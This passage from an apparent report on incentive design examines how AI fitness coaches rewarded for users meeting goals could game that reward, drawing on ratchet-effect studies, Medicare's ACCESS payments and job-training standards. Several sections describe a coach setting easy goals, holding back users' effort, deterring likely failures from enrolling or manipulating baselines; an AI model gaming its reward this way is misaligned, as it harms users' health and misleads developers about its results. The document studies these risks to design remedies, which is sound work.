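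Holding back also benefits the coach only if the user's extra walking fades. If she kept up 6,500 steps in the second week, she would meet her new goal on half the days, and the coach would earn 1.34 by pushing. Over two weeks, pushing earns the coach more than holding back as long as her average stays above about 5,670 steps. But gains from coaching often fade, as they did in the step-goal trials described earlier.

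A coach that weights the second week at less than about 90 per cent of the first would also do better by pushing. In the table, a coach rewarded only for the current week would push every time, so shortening the horizon removes the incentive to hold back, though not the incentive to choose easy goals.

### Laboratory experiments

Showing that a worker is holding back is hard because nobody else knows how much she could have done. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, measured holding back by paying students to stuff fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods. One group earned 20 cents per envelope throughout, so its members had no reason to slow down. They finished an average of 34.6 envelopes in the first period.

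Another group started on the same rate, but anyone who finished more than 29 envelopes in the first period would earn only 10 cents each in the second. A student who could do 34 and then 44 would make $11.20 by working normally and $14.60 by stopping at 29 in the first period. This group averaged 29.4 envelopes, and 71 per cent of its students finished 29 or fewer, compared with 24 per cent in the comparison group. More than a third of this group finished 28 or 29.

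The effect almost disappeared when the cut depended on the group. If at least four of seven students finished more than 29 envelopes, all seven would get the lower rate. Each student could rely on the others to slow down, and the average was 33.5 envelopes, not significantly different from 34.6. But when students had three minutes of private discussion before starting work, the average fell to 31.7 and 53 per cent of them finished 29 or fewer.

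These students knew the exact threshold and penalty. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a more realistic case, where a firm decided how much to demand after seeing the worker's output. Many workers who could have produced more chose low output in the first period so that the firm would not raise its demands. Competition in the labour market nearly eliminated the effect, presumably because a firm that exploited what it had learned could lose the worker. Users can also switch to another coach, but a new app that uses data from the same watch may have just as much information about them.

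Not every experiment has found the effect. Cardella and Depew describe one by Chaudhuri in which most able workers revealed their ability. The people playing the employers seldom responded by raising quotas, so the workers had little reason to hide it.

### Firms and schools

Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, studied managers of retail stores whose sales targets depended on the previous year's sales. Managers who were doing well after three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Those who did were more likely to meet the next year's target. Leone and Rock reported in 2002 that managers held down end-of-year results for similar reasons. Chance can also cause a drop after a good run, but it wouldn't obviously explain why the managers who slowed down were more likely to meet their next target.

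Bojilov and colleagues had a better source of variation. They studied CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, where about half of a salesperson's pay depended on sales relative to a monthly goal. In some parts of the company, supervisors set these goals as they saw fit, and some raised them after good months much more than others. In August 2016 the company moved those salespeople to a published formula:

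goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year.

After the change, good sales raised later goals less than before for salespeople with demanding supervisors, and more than before for the others. By comparing the two groups, Bojilov and colleagues estimated that weakening the link between sales and later goals by one standard deviation increased sales by 19 per cent on average. Moving from no link to an average one reduced sales about twice as much as moving from an average link to a strong one. They estimated that removing the link entirely would increase sales by 34 to 39 per cent, but call this an upper bound because no firm could credibly promise to ignore all past sales. The reorganisation also changed other things, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers controlled for them.

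The formula didn't end the problem. Its weights add up to one, so each extra crate sold eventually adds one crate to later goals, half of it a year later. In 507,152 daily sales records from after the change, salespeople slowed down as they approached their monthly goals. When they had reached 80 to 90 per cent of the goal, their daily sales were 8.3 per cent lower than earlier in the month, after adjustment for the date and other factors. Daily sales were 18.1 per cent lower between 100 and 110 per cent of the goal, and 27 per cent lower above 120 per cent.

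Part of this slowdown may have other causes. Commission stopped rising at 125 per cent of the goal, so salespeople near that point had less to gain. Customers who had bought a lot early in the month may also have needed less at the end. But a union document from 2017 shows that employees blamed the way the company set goals, which the document described as a brake on sales.

Schools can face the same incentive when they are judged by a formula based on their pupils' growth. Bojilov and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Macartney of schools that earned a bonus if pupils' scores grew enough from the previous level. Unlike the teachers who wrote their own targets, these schools could not choose an easier target directly, but a high score one year made the next year's target harder. Pupils' performance fell under these schemes, which fits the idea that teachers were holding back effort. However,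 the study measured pupils' scores, not what teachers did in class.

Some firms avoid raising targets by the full amount that managers exceeded them. Studies by Indjejikian and co-authors describe firms that compare managers with their peers and leave high performers' targets alone, so that these managers keep some of the benefit of their success. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* reports research by Bol and Lill on bank managers. When managers and supervisors trusted each other, supervisors carried 27 per cent of any excess over the target into the next target, but when trust was low, they carried over 60 per cent. Low-trust managers who had already met their annual target slowed to 87 per cent of the previous quarter's performance, while those who trusted their supervisors worked more steadily.

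This shows that firms can use targets without building all of a manager's good performance into the next one. It doesn't prove that smaller increases cause steadier work, since supervisors may give smaller increases to managers they trust because they are already reliable.

### When the coach holds back, and when the user does

When a user meets her walking goals, the coach may earn a separate reward, unlike in a firm, where the same person does the work and earns the reward. Either the user or the coach could hold back, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

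A coach can hold back by sending fewer reminders, scheduling an extra rest day, or congratulating the user on Thursday for meeting her weekly goal and suggesting that she take it easy. The incentive to do this is strongest once she has met the goal, because more walking that week earns the coach no further credit and makes the next goal harder. Good coaches recommend rest too, so a single suggestion is weak evidence of holding back. A coach that recommended rest mainly to users whose next goal depended on this week's steps would be more suspicious.

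As with easy goals, a coach can learn this without anyone intending it. If developers score whole eight-week programmes by the share of goals met and reinforce the best ones, programmes with undemanding early weeks will tend to score well. The evidence above comes from people, so we can only infer how strongly trained coaches would respond.

Users may hold back once they learn that a good week brings a harder goal. NutriWalking, for example, raises goals faster after an easy week, and a user can avoid this by saying that an easy walk was tiring. Most users don't earn money for meeting goals, and many want a harder goal as they get fitter, so they have less reason to hold back than a salesperson does. Users have more reason if their insurer pays them for each goal they meet, or if they dislike breaking a streak.

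Many people don't notice incentives of this kind. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, randomly assigned 1,294 new warehouse workers either to a scheme in which working faster led to harder targets later or to one in which it didn't. Under the researchers' model, fully rational workers would slow down by at least 5.5 per cent. The actual workers slowed down by 0.1 per cent, which could easily be chance. In a second, ten-month trial, the reduction was only about 1 per cent.

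The workers did respond to money, since their effort had risen by 12.5 per cent when the firm introduced bonuses with fixed targets. Most seem to have missed the link between their current speed and their later targets. In online experiments with the same workforce, 19 per cent mentioned this link when the scheme was complicated and 44 per cent when it was simple. Workers also held back more under the simple scheme. CCU's salespeople had years to learn how their goals worked, which may explain why they reacted so much more strongly.

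A coach often uses a fairly simple rule, such as setting next week's goal to this week's average. Most users can understand that rule, and a conversational coach will have to explain it if they ask. A more complicated rule might reduce holding back, and Abeler and colleagues found that complexity could benefit both the workers and the firm. But a user who doesn't understand how her coach sets her goals can't easily tell whether they suit her.

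The user and the coach may also have the same incentive. If the user enjoys meeting her goals and the coach earns a reward when she does, neither has a reason to avoid a week of easy targets.

### Remedies and what they cost

A designer can fix the goal for a long period, so that a good week has no effect on it. If the goal in the example stays at 5,000 for both weeks, the coach earns 1.47 by pushing the user and 1.13 by holding back. At the clothing retailer in *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets*, corporate staff set all twelve monthly targets for each store once a year, so a strong March can't raise April's target.

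Fixed goals fit badly when circumstances change. Unusual weather made the retailer's targets harder or easier, which let the researchers study how difficulty affects sales. A walker who sprains an ankle in February would have the same problem with a goal set in January. A designer can allow exceptions for illness, but each exception lets the coach influence the goal again. If goals stay fixed for a long period, the incentive to hold back also moves to the end of that period, as with the store managers who slowed down in the final quarter. The designer can partly avoid this by scheduling increases in advance, such as 5,000 steps in January and 5,500 in February, whatever the user does. The February goal may be wrong for her, but the coach can't make it easier by keeping her step count low in January.

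The company must also keep its promise. Cardella and Depew point out that employers can get around a promise not to cut a piece rate by moving workers to a new job with a new rate. A coaching company could similarly end the step goal early and start a goal for active minutes, using what it learned from the user's steps. CCU wrote its formula into employment contracts, which made later changes harder.

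The coach could also base the next goal on how comparable users did. If similar people walked 5,700 steps last month, it could propose 5,700 even to a user who had just averaged 6,500. IESE Business School describes a study of 376 similar branches of a travel company over five years. Comparing branches helps the company see whether a rise in sales is likely to last before it raises a target. Comparing walkers could likewise show that everyone walked more because May was sunny.

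Basing goals on a group's average does more to stop users from holding back than to stop coaches. One user among a hundred hardly affects the average, just as each student in the envelope experiment had little reason to slow down when the group's output decided the rate. But if one coach serves all hundred users, encouraging them all raises the average by as much as it raises a typical user's own results. Whether the coach learns to hold back depends on how it is trained. If developers score each user's results separately, the coach gets no signal that encouraging one user made another's goal harder. If they compare versions of the coach, and each version's goals depend on its own users' results, the version that encourages users less may score higher. The comparison group should therefore use a different coach or none.

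Targets based on comparable users also fit the individual less well. Two women of the same age and weight may need different targets because one is a nurse who walks all day and the other has arthritis. Matching on more characteristics helps, but leaves fewer people in each group. Matching on recent steps brings the ratchet back, because the coach can influence those steps and therefore which group the user joins. "Adjusting credit for the difficulty of the goal" returns to coaches that manipulate the baseline used to calculate their credit.

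The designer can also keep increases small. If the goal in the example can rise by at most 5 per cent a week, pushing the user raises the goal from 5,000 to 5,250 instead of 6,500. She then meets it on 57 per cent of days in the second week, and the coach earns 1.41 by pushing and 1.13 by holding back.

Weitzman's formula suggests a limit to this remedy. Carrying over a smaller share of each good result postpones the penalty of higher later goals without removing it, so slow increases work best when the coach's reward covers a short period. If each week's goal moves 3 per cent of the way towards last week's result, only about 31 per cent of the penalty for an extra step arrives within twelve weeks, compared with nearly all of it if the goal moves halfway.

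Using a percentile can have a similar effect. The adaptive step-goal rule described earlier sets each goal at the sixth-lowest daily step count from the last nine days, so once a day is among the user's three highest, extra steps that day don't raise the next goal. Several good days in a row still raise it.

Slow increases work worst for users who start well below what they can do. Someone with a goal of 5,000 steps a day who could manage 8,000 will reach that level in ten weeks if the goal rises 5 per cent a week, and in sixteen if it rises 3 per cent. Until then, the coach is rewarded for goals that are too easy. A designer could measure each user's ability before setting the starting goal, but a user or coach that expects the measurement has a reason to keep it low.

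## Having someone else fix the goal

A coach can set a goal too low only if it has some say in choosing it. A designer can therefore use an externally fixed goal, which is chosen by someone who gains nothing when the user succeeds. The coach can then no longer lower the goal, but it may still be able to choose which users it works with and which ones it works hardest for.

### Who could fix the goal

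The strictest arrangement is a single standard for everyone, such as 7,000 steps a day, that neither the coach nor the user can change. Outsiders can still choose a bad standard, such as the Dutch health app's default of 2,000 steps.

A coach that must choose from a menu of approved goals still has a little freedom. Suppose the menu offers the walker from the earlier examples 5,500, 6,500 or 7,500 steps. A coach rewarded when users meet their goals does best by steering her to 5,500, which she meets on 43 per cent of days, compared with 20 per cent for 7,500. The menu limits how easy the goal can be, but the coach still has an incentive to choose the easiest one, so that should be a goal the designer would be content for every user to get.

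The designer can also have a separate goal-setter, such as a clinician or a second AI model, pick a goal for each user. The goal can then suit the user better, but the goal-setter must have no stake in whether she meets it. A second model from the same vendor as the coach fails this condition if the product team tunes both to raise the attainment rate. The goal-setter also needs its own access to the user's data, because a coach that supplies all the information could make her look less fit than she is.

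With outside approval, the coach proposes a goal and someone else accepts or rejects it. This takes less work than setting goals from scratch, but it is a weaker check. Principals, for example, approved many easy targets that teachers had written. An approver who sees only "4,500 steps a day" can't tell whether the target is too low, so she needs at least the user's step history.

In the loosest arrangement, the user writes down any goal she likes before the coach takes part. The goal will reflect what she wants, but it may be much too easy or too hard, and the least active users in the Dutch study gained little from setting their own. The app can also influence her choice before the coach sends its first message, for instance by showing an example goal next to the empty box.

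### When to freeze the goal

The goal has to be fixed before the coach can influence it and before any of the results that count towards it are known. If the coach opens with a conversation about the user's hopes, the goal has to be fixed before that conversation. Wednesday is too late for the coach to settle a weekly goal, because some of that week's results are already known.

Many users want help choosing a goal, and fixing the goal early seems to rule that out. An assistant that isn't rewarded for attainment could instead hold the first conversation and record the goal before the rewarded coach takes over. The record should include the number, the measure and the deadline, since a coach can make any of the three easier to meet. It should also list the users, or the coach could raise its attainment rate by losing those who are struggling.

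If the user changes her goal halfway through, the coach should help her with the new one, but its credit for that period should still depend on the old one. If she breaks her ankle, someone with no stake in the result can decide to drop the period from the coach's record.

### A diabetes coach judged by fixed benchmarks

One trial judged an AI coach and human coaches by the same standard. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes and excess weight to one of two year-long programmes. One used an app with a connected scale and no human coach, and the other used trained human coaches who worked remotely.

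The benchmarks came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that, after twelve months, a participant had to have an HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months) below 6.5 per cent. She also had to have lost at least 5 per cent of her weight, lost at least 4 per cent while being physically active, or lowered her HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

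In the AI group, 31.7 per cent of people met the CDC's benchmarks, compared with 31.9 per cent in the human-coached group. The trial was designed to test whether the AI programme was not much worse than human coaching, and its results make a deficit of more than about eight percentage points unlikely. People in the AI group were more likely to start and finish their programme, according to the review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, so the AI coach would have done better than the human coaches if success had been measured by completion.

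Neither programme could improve its result by setting easier goals, which makes the comparison more convincing than one based on goals that coaches had helped to choose. But some people may meet even a fixed benchmark without a coach. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes an earlier trial of Alive-PD, an automated programme for people with prediabetes. Over six months, HbA1c fell by an average of 0.26 points with the programme and by 0.18 points with usual care. Some people in the usual-care group presumably improved by 0.2 points or more, enough to pass that part of the CDC's test. The trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues had no group without a programme, so it can't show how many more people met the benchmark because of either kind of coach.

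Alive-PD also shows that a coach can keep setting goals if it is judged on something else. Its algorithms chose each user's weekly goals for diet, exercise and weight, but the researchers judged the programme by blood tests and body measurements, which easier weekly goals would not have improved.

### How Medicare's ACCESS model pays

The largest test of externally fixed goals for this kind of coaching, ACCESS, began on 5 July 2026. It is a ten-year payment experiment in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. Under ACCESS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays organisations that use technology to treat chronic conditions. CMS's *Request for Applications* gives app-based lifestyle and dietary coaching as an example. TechTarget's *CMS taps Verily, Noom, 150+ others to participate in ACCESS model* lists Noom, Weight Watchers and Verily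 among the first group of more than 150 organisations.

CMS chooses the measures and the targets. In the programme for early heart, kidney and metabolic disease, a patient meets the blood pressure target if her systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) ends the year below 130 or has fallen by at least 15. Someone who starts at 160 can meet the target by reaching 145. These targets come from CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which covers the period to the end of 2027. The earlier request for applications gave a fall of 10 as its example.

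A patient counts as a success only if she meets every target that applies to her. CMS pays up to $360 for her first year, of which Medicare's share is $288 and hers is $72, although organisations may waive her share. Half of Medicare's share arrives in monthly instalments, and CMS withholds the other half until it has seen the results. An organisation earns full payment if at least 50 per cent of its patients succeed. Below that,

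share of full payment = success rate / 50 per cent,

but CMS never takes away more than half.

| Patients who meet all their targets | Share of full payment | Medicare pays per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | $288 |
| 50% | 100% | $288 |
| 40% | 80% | $230 |
| 30% | 60% | $173 |
| 20% | 50% | $144 |

At 40 per cent, for example, the organisation earns 40/50, or 80 per cent. It has already received 50 per cent, so CMS releases another 30 per cent. A separate reduction applies if too many patients start similar treatment elsewhere, and CMS uses the larger of the two reductions.

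An app in this scheme may set a patient any step goal, because CMS doesn't count step goals. If the app sets a trivial goal and her blood pressure stays at 160, the organisation gets no credit for her.

ACCESS is too new to have results. The first patients finish their year in July 2027, and organisations then have another 60 days to report the final measurements. The government is expanding it anyway. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the additions include chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and quitting tobacco. Several large private insurers have also promised to adopt similar payments, so any weakness in the rules could spread beyond Medicare.

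### Choosing patients who will succeed easily

An organisation that can't change the target can try to enrol people who will meet it anyway. If success required ending below 130, a patient who started at 160 would have to lower her blood pressure by more than 30, and organisations would have good reason to avoid her. With the alternative target, nobody has to lower it by more than 15. CMS gives this as its reason for measuring improvement from each patient's own starting point.

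This reduces the incentive to be selective but doesn't remove it. A patient who starts at 132 needs to lose only 3 points. Patients with fewer conditions also have fewer targets to meet. Someone with high blood pressure alone has two, for blood pressure and weight, while someone who also has high cholesterol and prediabetes has four. If patients have an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each target, the first meets all of them 64 per cent of the time and the second 41 per cent. CMS pays the same for both. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* lists concerns about the scheme, including its flat payments, which don't adjust for how ill patients are.

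CMS has several rules against dropping difficult patients after they enrol. An organisation can remove a patient only in a few cases, such as when she moves away or loses touch despite its efforts to reach her. Patients who leave by choice or stop responding still count as failures in the success rate.

Another rule covers people whose blood pressure is high only because they are nervous at the doctor's. A patient has to leave the scheme if she joined only because of reported high blood pressure, takes no medication for it, and has normal readings at home. The organisation can keep up to two months of payments if it submits those home readings, but otherwise has to repay everything. Without this rule, it could claim the difference between a nervous reading and a calm one as an improvement.

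Organisations have more room to select patients before enrolment. CMS has its own list of patients who can't take part, and applicants can propose further exclusions. They are asked on the application form for a reason based on patient safety, in no more than 500 characters, and CMS has to approve it. No organisation may exclude an entire condition. It can still be hard to tell whether an exclusion is meant to protect patients or to improve the organisation's results. An exercise app might sensibly exclude people who have recently had a fall, who may also be the least likely to meet the targets. CMS could check by looking at how often the excluded patients succeed with organisations that accept them.

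Organisations can select patients more subtly by advertising to them directly. An app that advertises mainly to keen walkers excludes no one, but it will probably attract people who are easier to treat.

CMS also normally pays an organisation half the usual rate for a new patient who already meets all her targets. In the two heart and metabolic programmes, however, it pays the full rate if another clinician referred her. Suppose 30 of an organisation's 100 new patients are such referrals, and all of them stay on target. The organisation then needs only 20 successes among the other 70 to earn full payment. Keeping a patient's blood pressure under control can take work, so these payments aren't necessarily wasted, but the success rate is a poor measure of how much patients improved.

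The randomised evaluation is a better guide to that. CMS randomly assigns about one in ten eligible applicants to a control group that can't join for a year. Both groups come from the same pool, so selective advertising affects them equally, and the difference between their results should show what ACCESS adds for the people it attracts. But the evaluation doesn't change what any organisation earns. CMS will also publish each organisation's results after a statistical adjustment for its patients' risks. "Adjusting credit for the difficulty of the goal" examines this method.

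An AI coach that handles its own sign-ups could learn to select users who are likely to meet their goals, even if nobody tells it to. If a discouraging description of the programme tends to deter people from joining, and those who would have failed are the easiest to deter, a coach rewarded for attainment scores better by discouraging them. Developers can prevent this by having a different system handle enrolment, or by including everyone who asked to join when they measure attainment.

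### Neglecting people far from the threshold

A fixed threshold also affects how a coach divides its effort among its users. Suppose everyone's goal is 7,000 steps a day, each person's daily count has a standard deviation of 1,500, and extra attention from the coach adds 1,000 steps a day to a user's count.

| Her average without extra attention | Days on which she meets the goal | With extra attention |
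|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 6,500 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 99.6% |

The coach gains about 26 percentage points by helping the woman in the middle row and about 2 by helping either of the others, although all three would walk the same extra distance. The woman in the top row probably needs the exercise most.

An AI coach can send a thousand messages almost as easily as one, so lack of time is less of a reason for it to neglect anyone. But training can also lead it to neglect the least active users. If they almost never meet their goals, a coach trained on met goals learns very little about what helps them.

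ACCESS moves the threshold closer to patients who start far from it, but its payment formula also has thresholds. For an organisation with 100 patients, each extra success between 25 and 50 raises Medicare's payment by 2 per cent, or $576. The 51st success adds nothing, and the tenth adds nothing either. At ten successes CMS has already made its maximum reduction, although it may expel organisations with very poor results. An organisation that expects 60 successes therefore has little immediate financial reason to spend more on the other 40 patients. It does have some reason to if patients and doctors read its published results.

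### Goals that fit nobody well

The same standard can be too easy for one person and dangerous for another. Someone who started at 132 may need a more ambitious target than staying just below 130, while pushing a frail patient that low with medication may do more harm than good. CMS excludes frail patients over 80, and says it will look for overly intensive treatment and may remove organisations that persist in it. It also describes 15 points as the smallest clinically meaningful improvement, not the patient's final goal. A coach should tell users this, because someone who goes from 160 to 145 could otherwise easily believe she has finished.

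Targets based on a starting point also depend on how and when that starting point is measured. ACCESS organisations have up to 60 days after enrolment to report the first measurement, and a higher one makes it easier to show improvement. CMS requires blood pressure to be an average of at least three readings from a cuff that transmits them automatically, but it accepts weights that patients report from their bathroom scales.

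Organisations have more choice over the final measurement. CMS originally wanted it taken at the end of the year, to check that improvements had lasted. Its later guidance lets organisations report success up to 90 days early in the heart and metabolic programmes, and up to 180 days early for pain and mental health. The success still counts if the patient gets worse afterwards. Suppose a patient's average blood pressure is really 134, and each set of readings varies around that with a standard deviation of 6. One set has a 25 per cent chance of coming out below 130. If the organisation takes five independent sets and reports the lowest, the chance is 77 per cent. CMS would see the other four sets only if it asked for the device's records, which it can do.

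ACCESS also resets the starting point each year. A patient who went from 160 to 145 has to lose another 15 points or get below 130, while one who reached 128 only has to stay below 130. ACCESS therefore ratchets up the target for patients who improve without reaching control. The new target still applies if the patient moves to another organisation.

### Removing the credit during training

Developers can also let the coach influence the goal but train it so that it gains nothing by doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a general version of this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if the state it should be in is hard to specify and the part is easy to manipulate deliberately. Their main example is a person's preferences, and a user's goal fits the description well.

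The method starts with a diagram of what affects what. The coach's message affects the user's goal, the goal affects how far the user walks, and both the goal and the walking affect the reward. Developers then remove the arrow from the message to the goal and calculate the reward using the goal that some default action would have produced. Ordinary training maximises U(a, Zₐ), where U is the total reward, a is the coach's action and Zₐ is the goal that results from it. The path-specific objective is U(a, Z_ā), where ā is the default action and Z_ā is the goal that would have resulted from it.

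Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers can estimate that goal by keeping it at its current value, assuming a rule for how goals usually change, or simulating what would have happened under a policy they trust. Armstrong and colleagues propose scoring an agent by what would have happened without it, which is a special case of the method.

In one demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a man is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if he stays where he is whatever the agent does. If he ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. A coach trained like this would adapt if the user lowered her own goal because of an illness, but would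 gain nothing by persuading her to lower it.

For a coach, the full method removes too much. A harder goal raises the bar for the reward, but it also makes people walk more, and the method ignores both effects. The coach would then get the same reward for proposing 3,000 steps as for 8,000, so it would have no reason to choose an easy goal or a good one. Farquhar and colleagues' general definition also allows developers to remove only some of the arrows. They could cut the arrow from the goal to the bar and keep the one from the goal to the walking, by counting the user's actual steps against a goal fixed earlier. The coach then has a reason to propose 8,000 steps rather than 3,000, because our walker reaches any fixed bar more often with the harder goal.

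This simpler version needs only a record of the old goal, but it can fail when training covers several weeks. If developers freeze a new goal every Monday and add up eight weeks of rewards, the coach can still gain by talking the user into an easier goal for the next week. To remove that incentive, developers have to keep scoring the effects of each week's conversation against that week's goal in every later week.

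The full method is much harder to apply. Beyond a single step, developers can't measure the effects it relies on through experiments alone, so they have to make further assumptions or use a simulation. A simulation for a coach would need simulated users who respond to advice as real people do. Developers also need the right diagram, and have to decide what the coach shouldn't try to influence. That decision is partly ethical, because coaching is meant to change some of what people want.

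Even if this works, the goals may still drift. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained simulated systems to recommend articles to users who became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but it didn't stop the change, and tastes shifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. A coach could similarly lower users' goals through habit or a cautious prompt, as Bloom's coach seems to have done.

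## Adjusting credit for the difficulty of the goal

A designer can also let the coach choose the goal but adjust its credit for difficulty, so that it gets less credit when the user meets a goal they were likely to meet. Some obvious formulas for this still reward the coach for setting easy goals, and the better ones need an estimate of what the user would have done without the coach.

### Four formulas

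The walker in the step-count example averages 5,000 steps a day without a goal. Let P be the share of days on which she meets the coach's goal, and q the share on which she would have walked that far anyway. For a goal of 7,000 steps, P is 25 per cent and q is 9 per cent.

The simplest formula multiplies each success by the size of the goal, so a success at 8,000 steps earns twice as much as one at 4,000. The second multiplies each success by how far the goal is above her baseline. The third divides each success by q, so reaching a goal that she would have reached anyway on one day in ten earns ten points. The fourth gives one point for a success and none for a failure, then subtracts q in both cases. The table shows the coach's average credit per day, with steps counted in thousands.

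| Goal | P | q | Success × goal | Success × part above baseline | Success ÷ q | Success − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 91% | 91% | 2.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 75% | 75% | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 37% | 25% | 2.2 | 0.37 | 1.5 | +0.12 |
| 7,000 | 25% | 9% | 1.8 | 0.50 | 2.8 | +0.16 |
| 8,000 | 16% | 2% | 1.3 | 0.48 | 7.0 | +0.14 |

Multiplying the credit for each success by the size of the goal works worst. The coach gets the most credit by setting a goal of about 3,900 steps, which is below the user's baseline and doesn't change how much she walks. Raising the goal from 4,000 to 5,000 steps makes each success worth 25 per cent more, but she succeeds a third less often.

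Counting only the part above the baseline removes the reward for such goals, and the coach's best choice becomes a goal between 7,000 and 7,500. But this formula also gives credit for luck. A user who ignores her goals still walks 6,000 steps on one day in four. A coach that had no effect on her would still receive 0.25, half the credit for setting a good goal for someone who responds.

Dividing by q favours 8,000, the hardest goal at which our user keeps trying and the one that makes her walk the most. But it gives too much credit for rare successes. Suppose the coach isn't sure whether she would give up at 8,000. If she does, its credit averages 1.0, compared with 2.8 for a safe goal of 7,000. The coach gains by setting 8,000 even if it estimates only a 30 per cent chance that she will keep going, although she would walk more on average only if that chance were above two thirds. Small errors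 in the baseline also change the credit a lot. If the recorded baseline is 4,500 instead of 5,000, the credit for a goal of 8,000 rises from 7 to about 16.

Subtracting q is safer. A goal that changes nothing earns zero on average, whatever its difficulty, so the coach has no reason to gamble on 8,000. With a goal of 7,000, the coach earns 0.91 on a day when she succeeds and loses 0.09 on a day when she doesn't. Averaged over many days, the credit measures how much the coaching raised her chance of success. This formula also rewards small steps that are hard for the person taking them. If a depressed patient would go for a ten-minute walk on 20 per cent of days without the coach and on 70 per cent with its help, the coach earns an average of 0.50 a day.

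The formula counts successes, though, not steps. A goal of 8,000 would get our user to walk 500 more steps than a goal of 7,000, yet it earns the coach slightly less credit. The goal that earns the most credit also depends on how much her results vary. If the designer scores weekly averages, which vary less than single days, that goal falls to about 5,800, and she walks about 400 extra steps a day instead of 1,000.

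A coach could also exploit the formula by setting contrived goals. Hardly anyone walks round the block at exactly 7.10 every morning, so q is close to zero, but many people would do it if asked. If the user complied on 90 per cent of days, the coach would receive about 0.90 credit a day for a goal that might add a few hundred steps. The designer therefore has to limit which measures count.

### When the baseline is wrong

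Suppose the system has recorded our user's baseline as 4,000 steps when it is really 5,000. It then calculates that she would reach 5,000 on 25 per cent of days without the coach, although she actually does so on half. With a goal of 5,000, the coach earns +0.25 a day with no change in her behaviour, which is more than it could earn from any step goal if the baseline were right. The error also makes easier goals more attractive. A goal of 7,000 now earns +0.23, less than a goal of 5,000, and the goal that earns the most credit is about 5,800.

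A baseline that is too high denies the coach credit for real improvement. If a user walks 6,000 steps a day but the system has recorded 7,000, a goal of 7,000 earns the coach no credit even though she has to walk 1,000 more steps a day to meet it, so a coach that could choose its users would try to avoid her.

A baseline can easily come out too low. If the system uses one week's average and she leaves her watch at home for a day, it will record about 4,300 for a week of ordinary walking. If the coach can choose among her last four weeks, the lowest will typically be about 4,400. The coach could also tell her to take things easy while it measures her baseline, which would create the ratchet effect before the first goal. Even if nobody cheats, people may sign up after an unusually lazy month, and some of their later improvement would have happened anyway.

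Forecasting errors in both directions won't cancel out over many users if the coach knows more than the forecaster. For example, a user may mention in conversation that she had flu during the baseline week, and the coach can then propose a goal that she will reach once she recovers.

### Adjusted standards in American job training

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) gave the staff of local agencies a similar advantage. More than 620 agencies trained poor Americans for work, and the government compared each agency's results with a numerical standard. One measure was the share of trainees who had a job 13 weeks after leaving. The agencies could largely choose whom to enrol, and had room for only 1 to 3 per cent of those eligible. They could score well by picking people who would have found work anyway, which economists call cream-skimming.

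The Department of Labor tried to prevent this by adjusting each agency's standard for the people it enrolled. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, describe the rule, which in simplified form is

standard = m₀ − (β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

Here m₀ is a common starting level, each x is the share of an agency's trainees with some characteristic, and each β is a weight that the department estimated from past results. In 1992–93 the starting level for employment was 86 per cent, and the weight for people who hadn't finished high school was 18.4 percentage points. An agency that enrolled only high-school dropouts therefore faced a standard 18.4 points lower than that of an otherwise similar agency that enrolled none. Standards in 1993 ranged from 37 to 74 per cent.

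The weights changed three times between 1993 and 1998, which let the researchers test whether agencies responded. When the weight for a group rose, agencies enrolled more people from that group. These additional trainees did worse than those the agencies had already been taking. Courty and his co-authors infer that case workers could tell which members of a group, such as dropouts, had the best prospects, and had been enrolling them first. In the published version, Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011) conclude that the adjustment curbed cream-skimming between groups but still allowed it within groups.

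That inference is plausible, but an agency that takes more people from a group may also give each of them less help. The weights for a second standard, based on earnings, had no clear effect on enrolment. The 2008 draft describes cream-skimming within groups as a minor problem. A typical increase in a group's weight lowered its employment rate by only about 2 points, whereas employment rates had a standard deviation of about 43 points across groups. But many groups contained only a few people at each agency, so chance alone would produce rates of 0 or 100 per cent. The comparison probably makes the remaining problem look smaller than it was.

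The adjustment corrected for who the trainees were but not for what agencies did with them, so agencies could also improve their scores in other ways. *Setting the Standards* (Courty, Heinrich and Marschke, 2011) describes an incentive to place people in jobs quickly instead of giving them longer training, and managers who timed trainees' departures to improve the year's results. A coach can get round a similar adjustment by changing the measure or the deadline, unless the forecaster estimates q for the exact goal the user sees.

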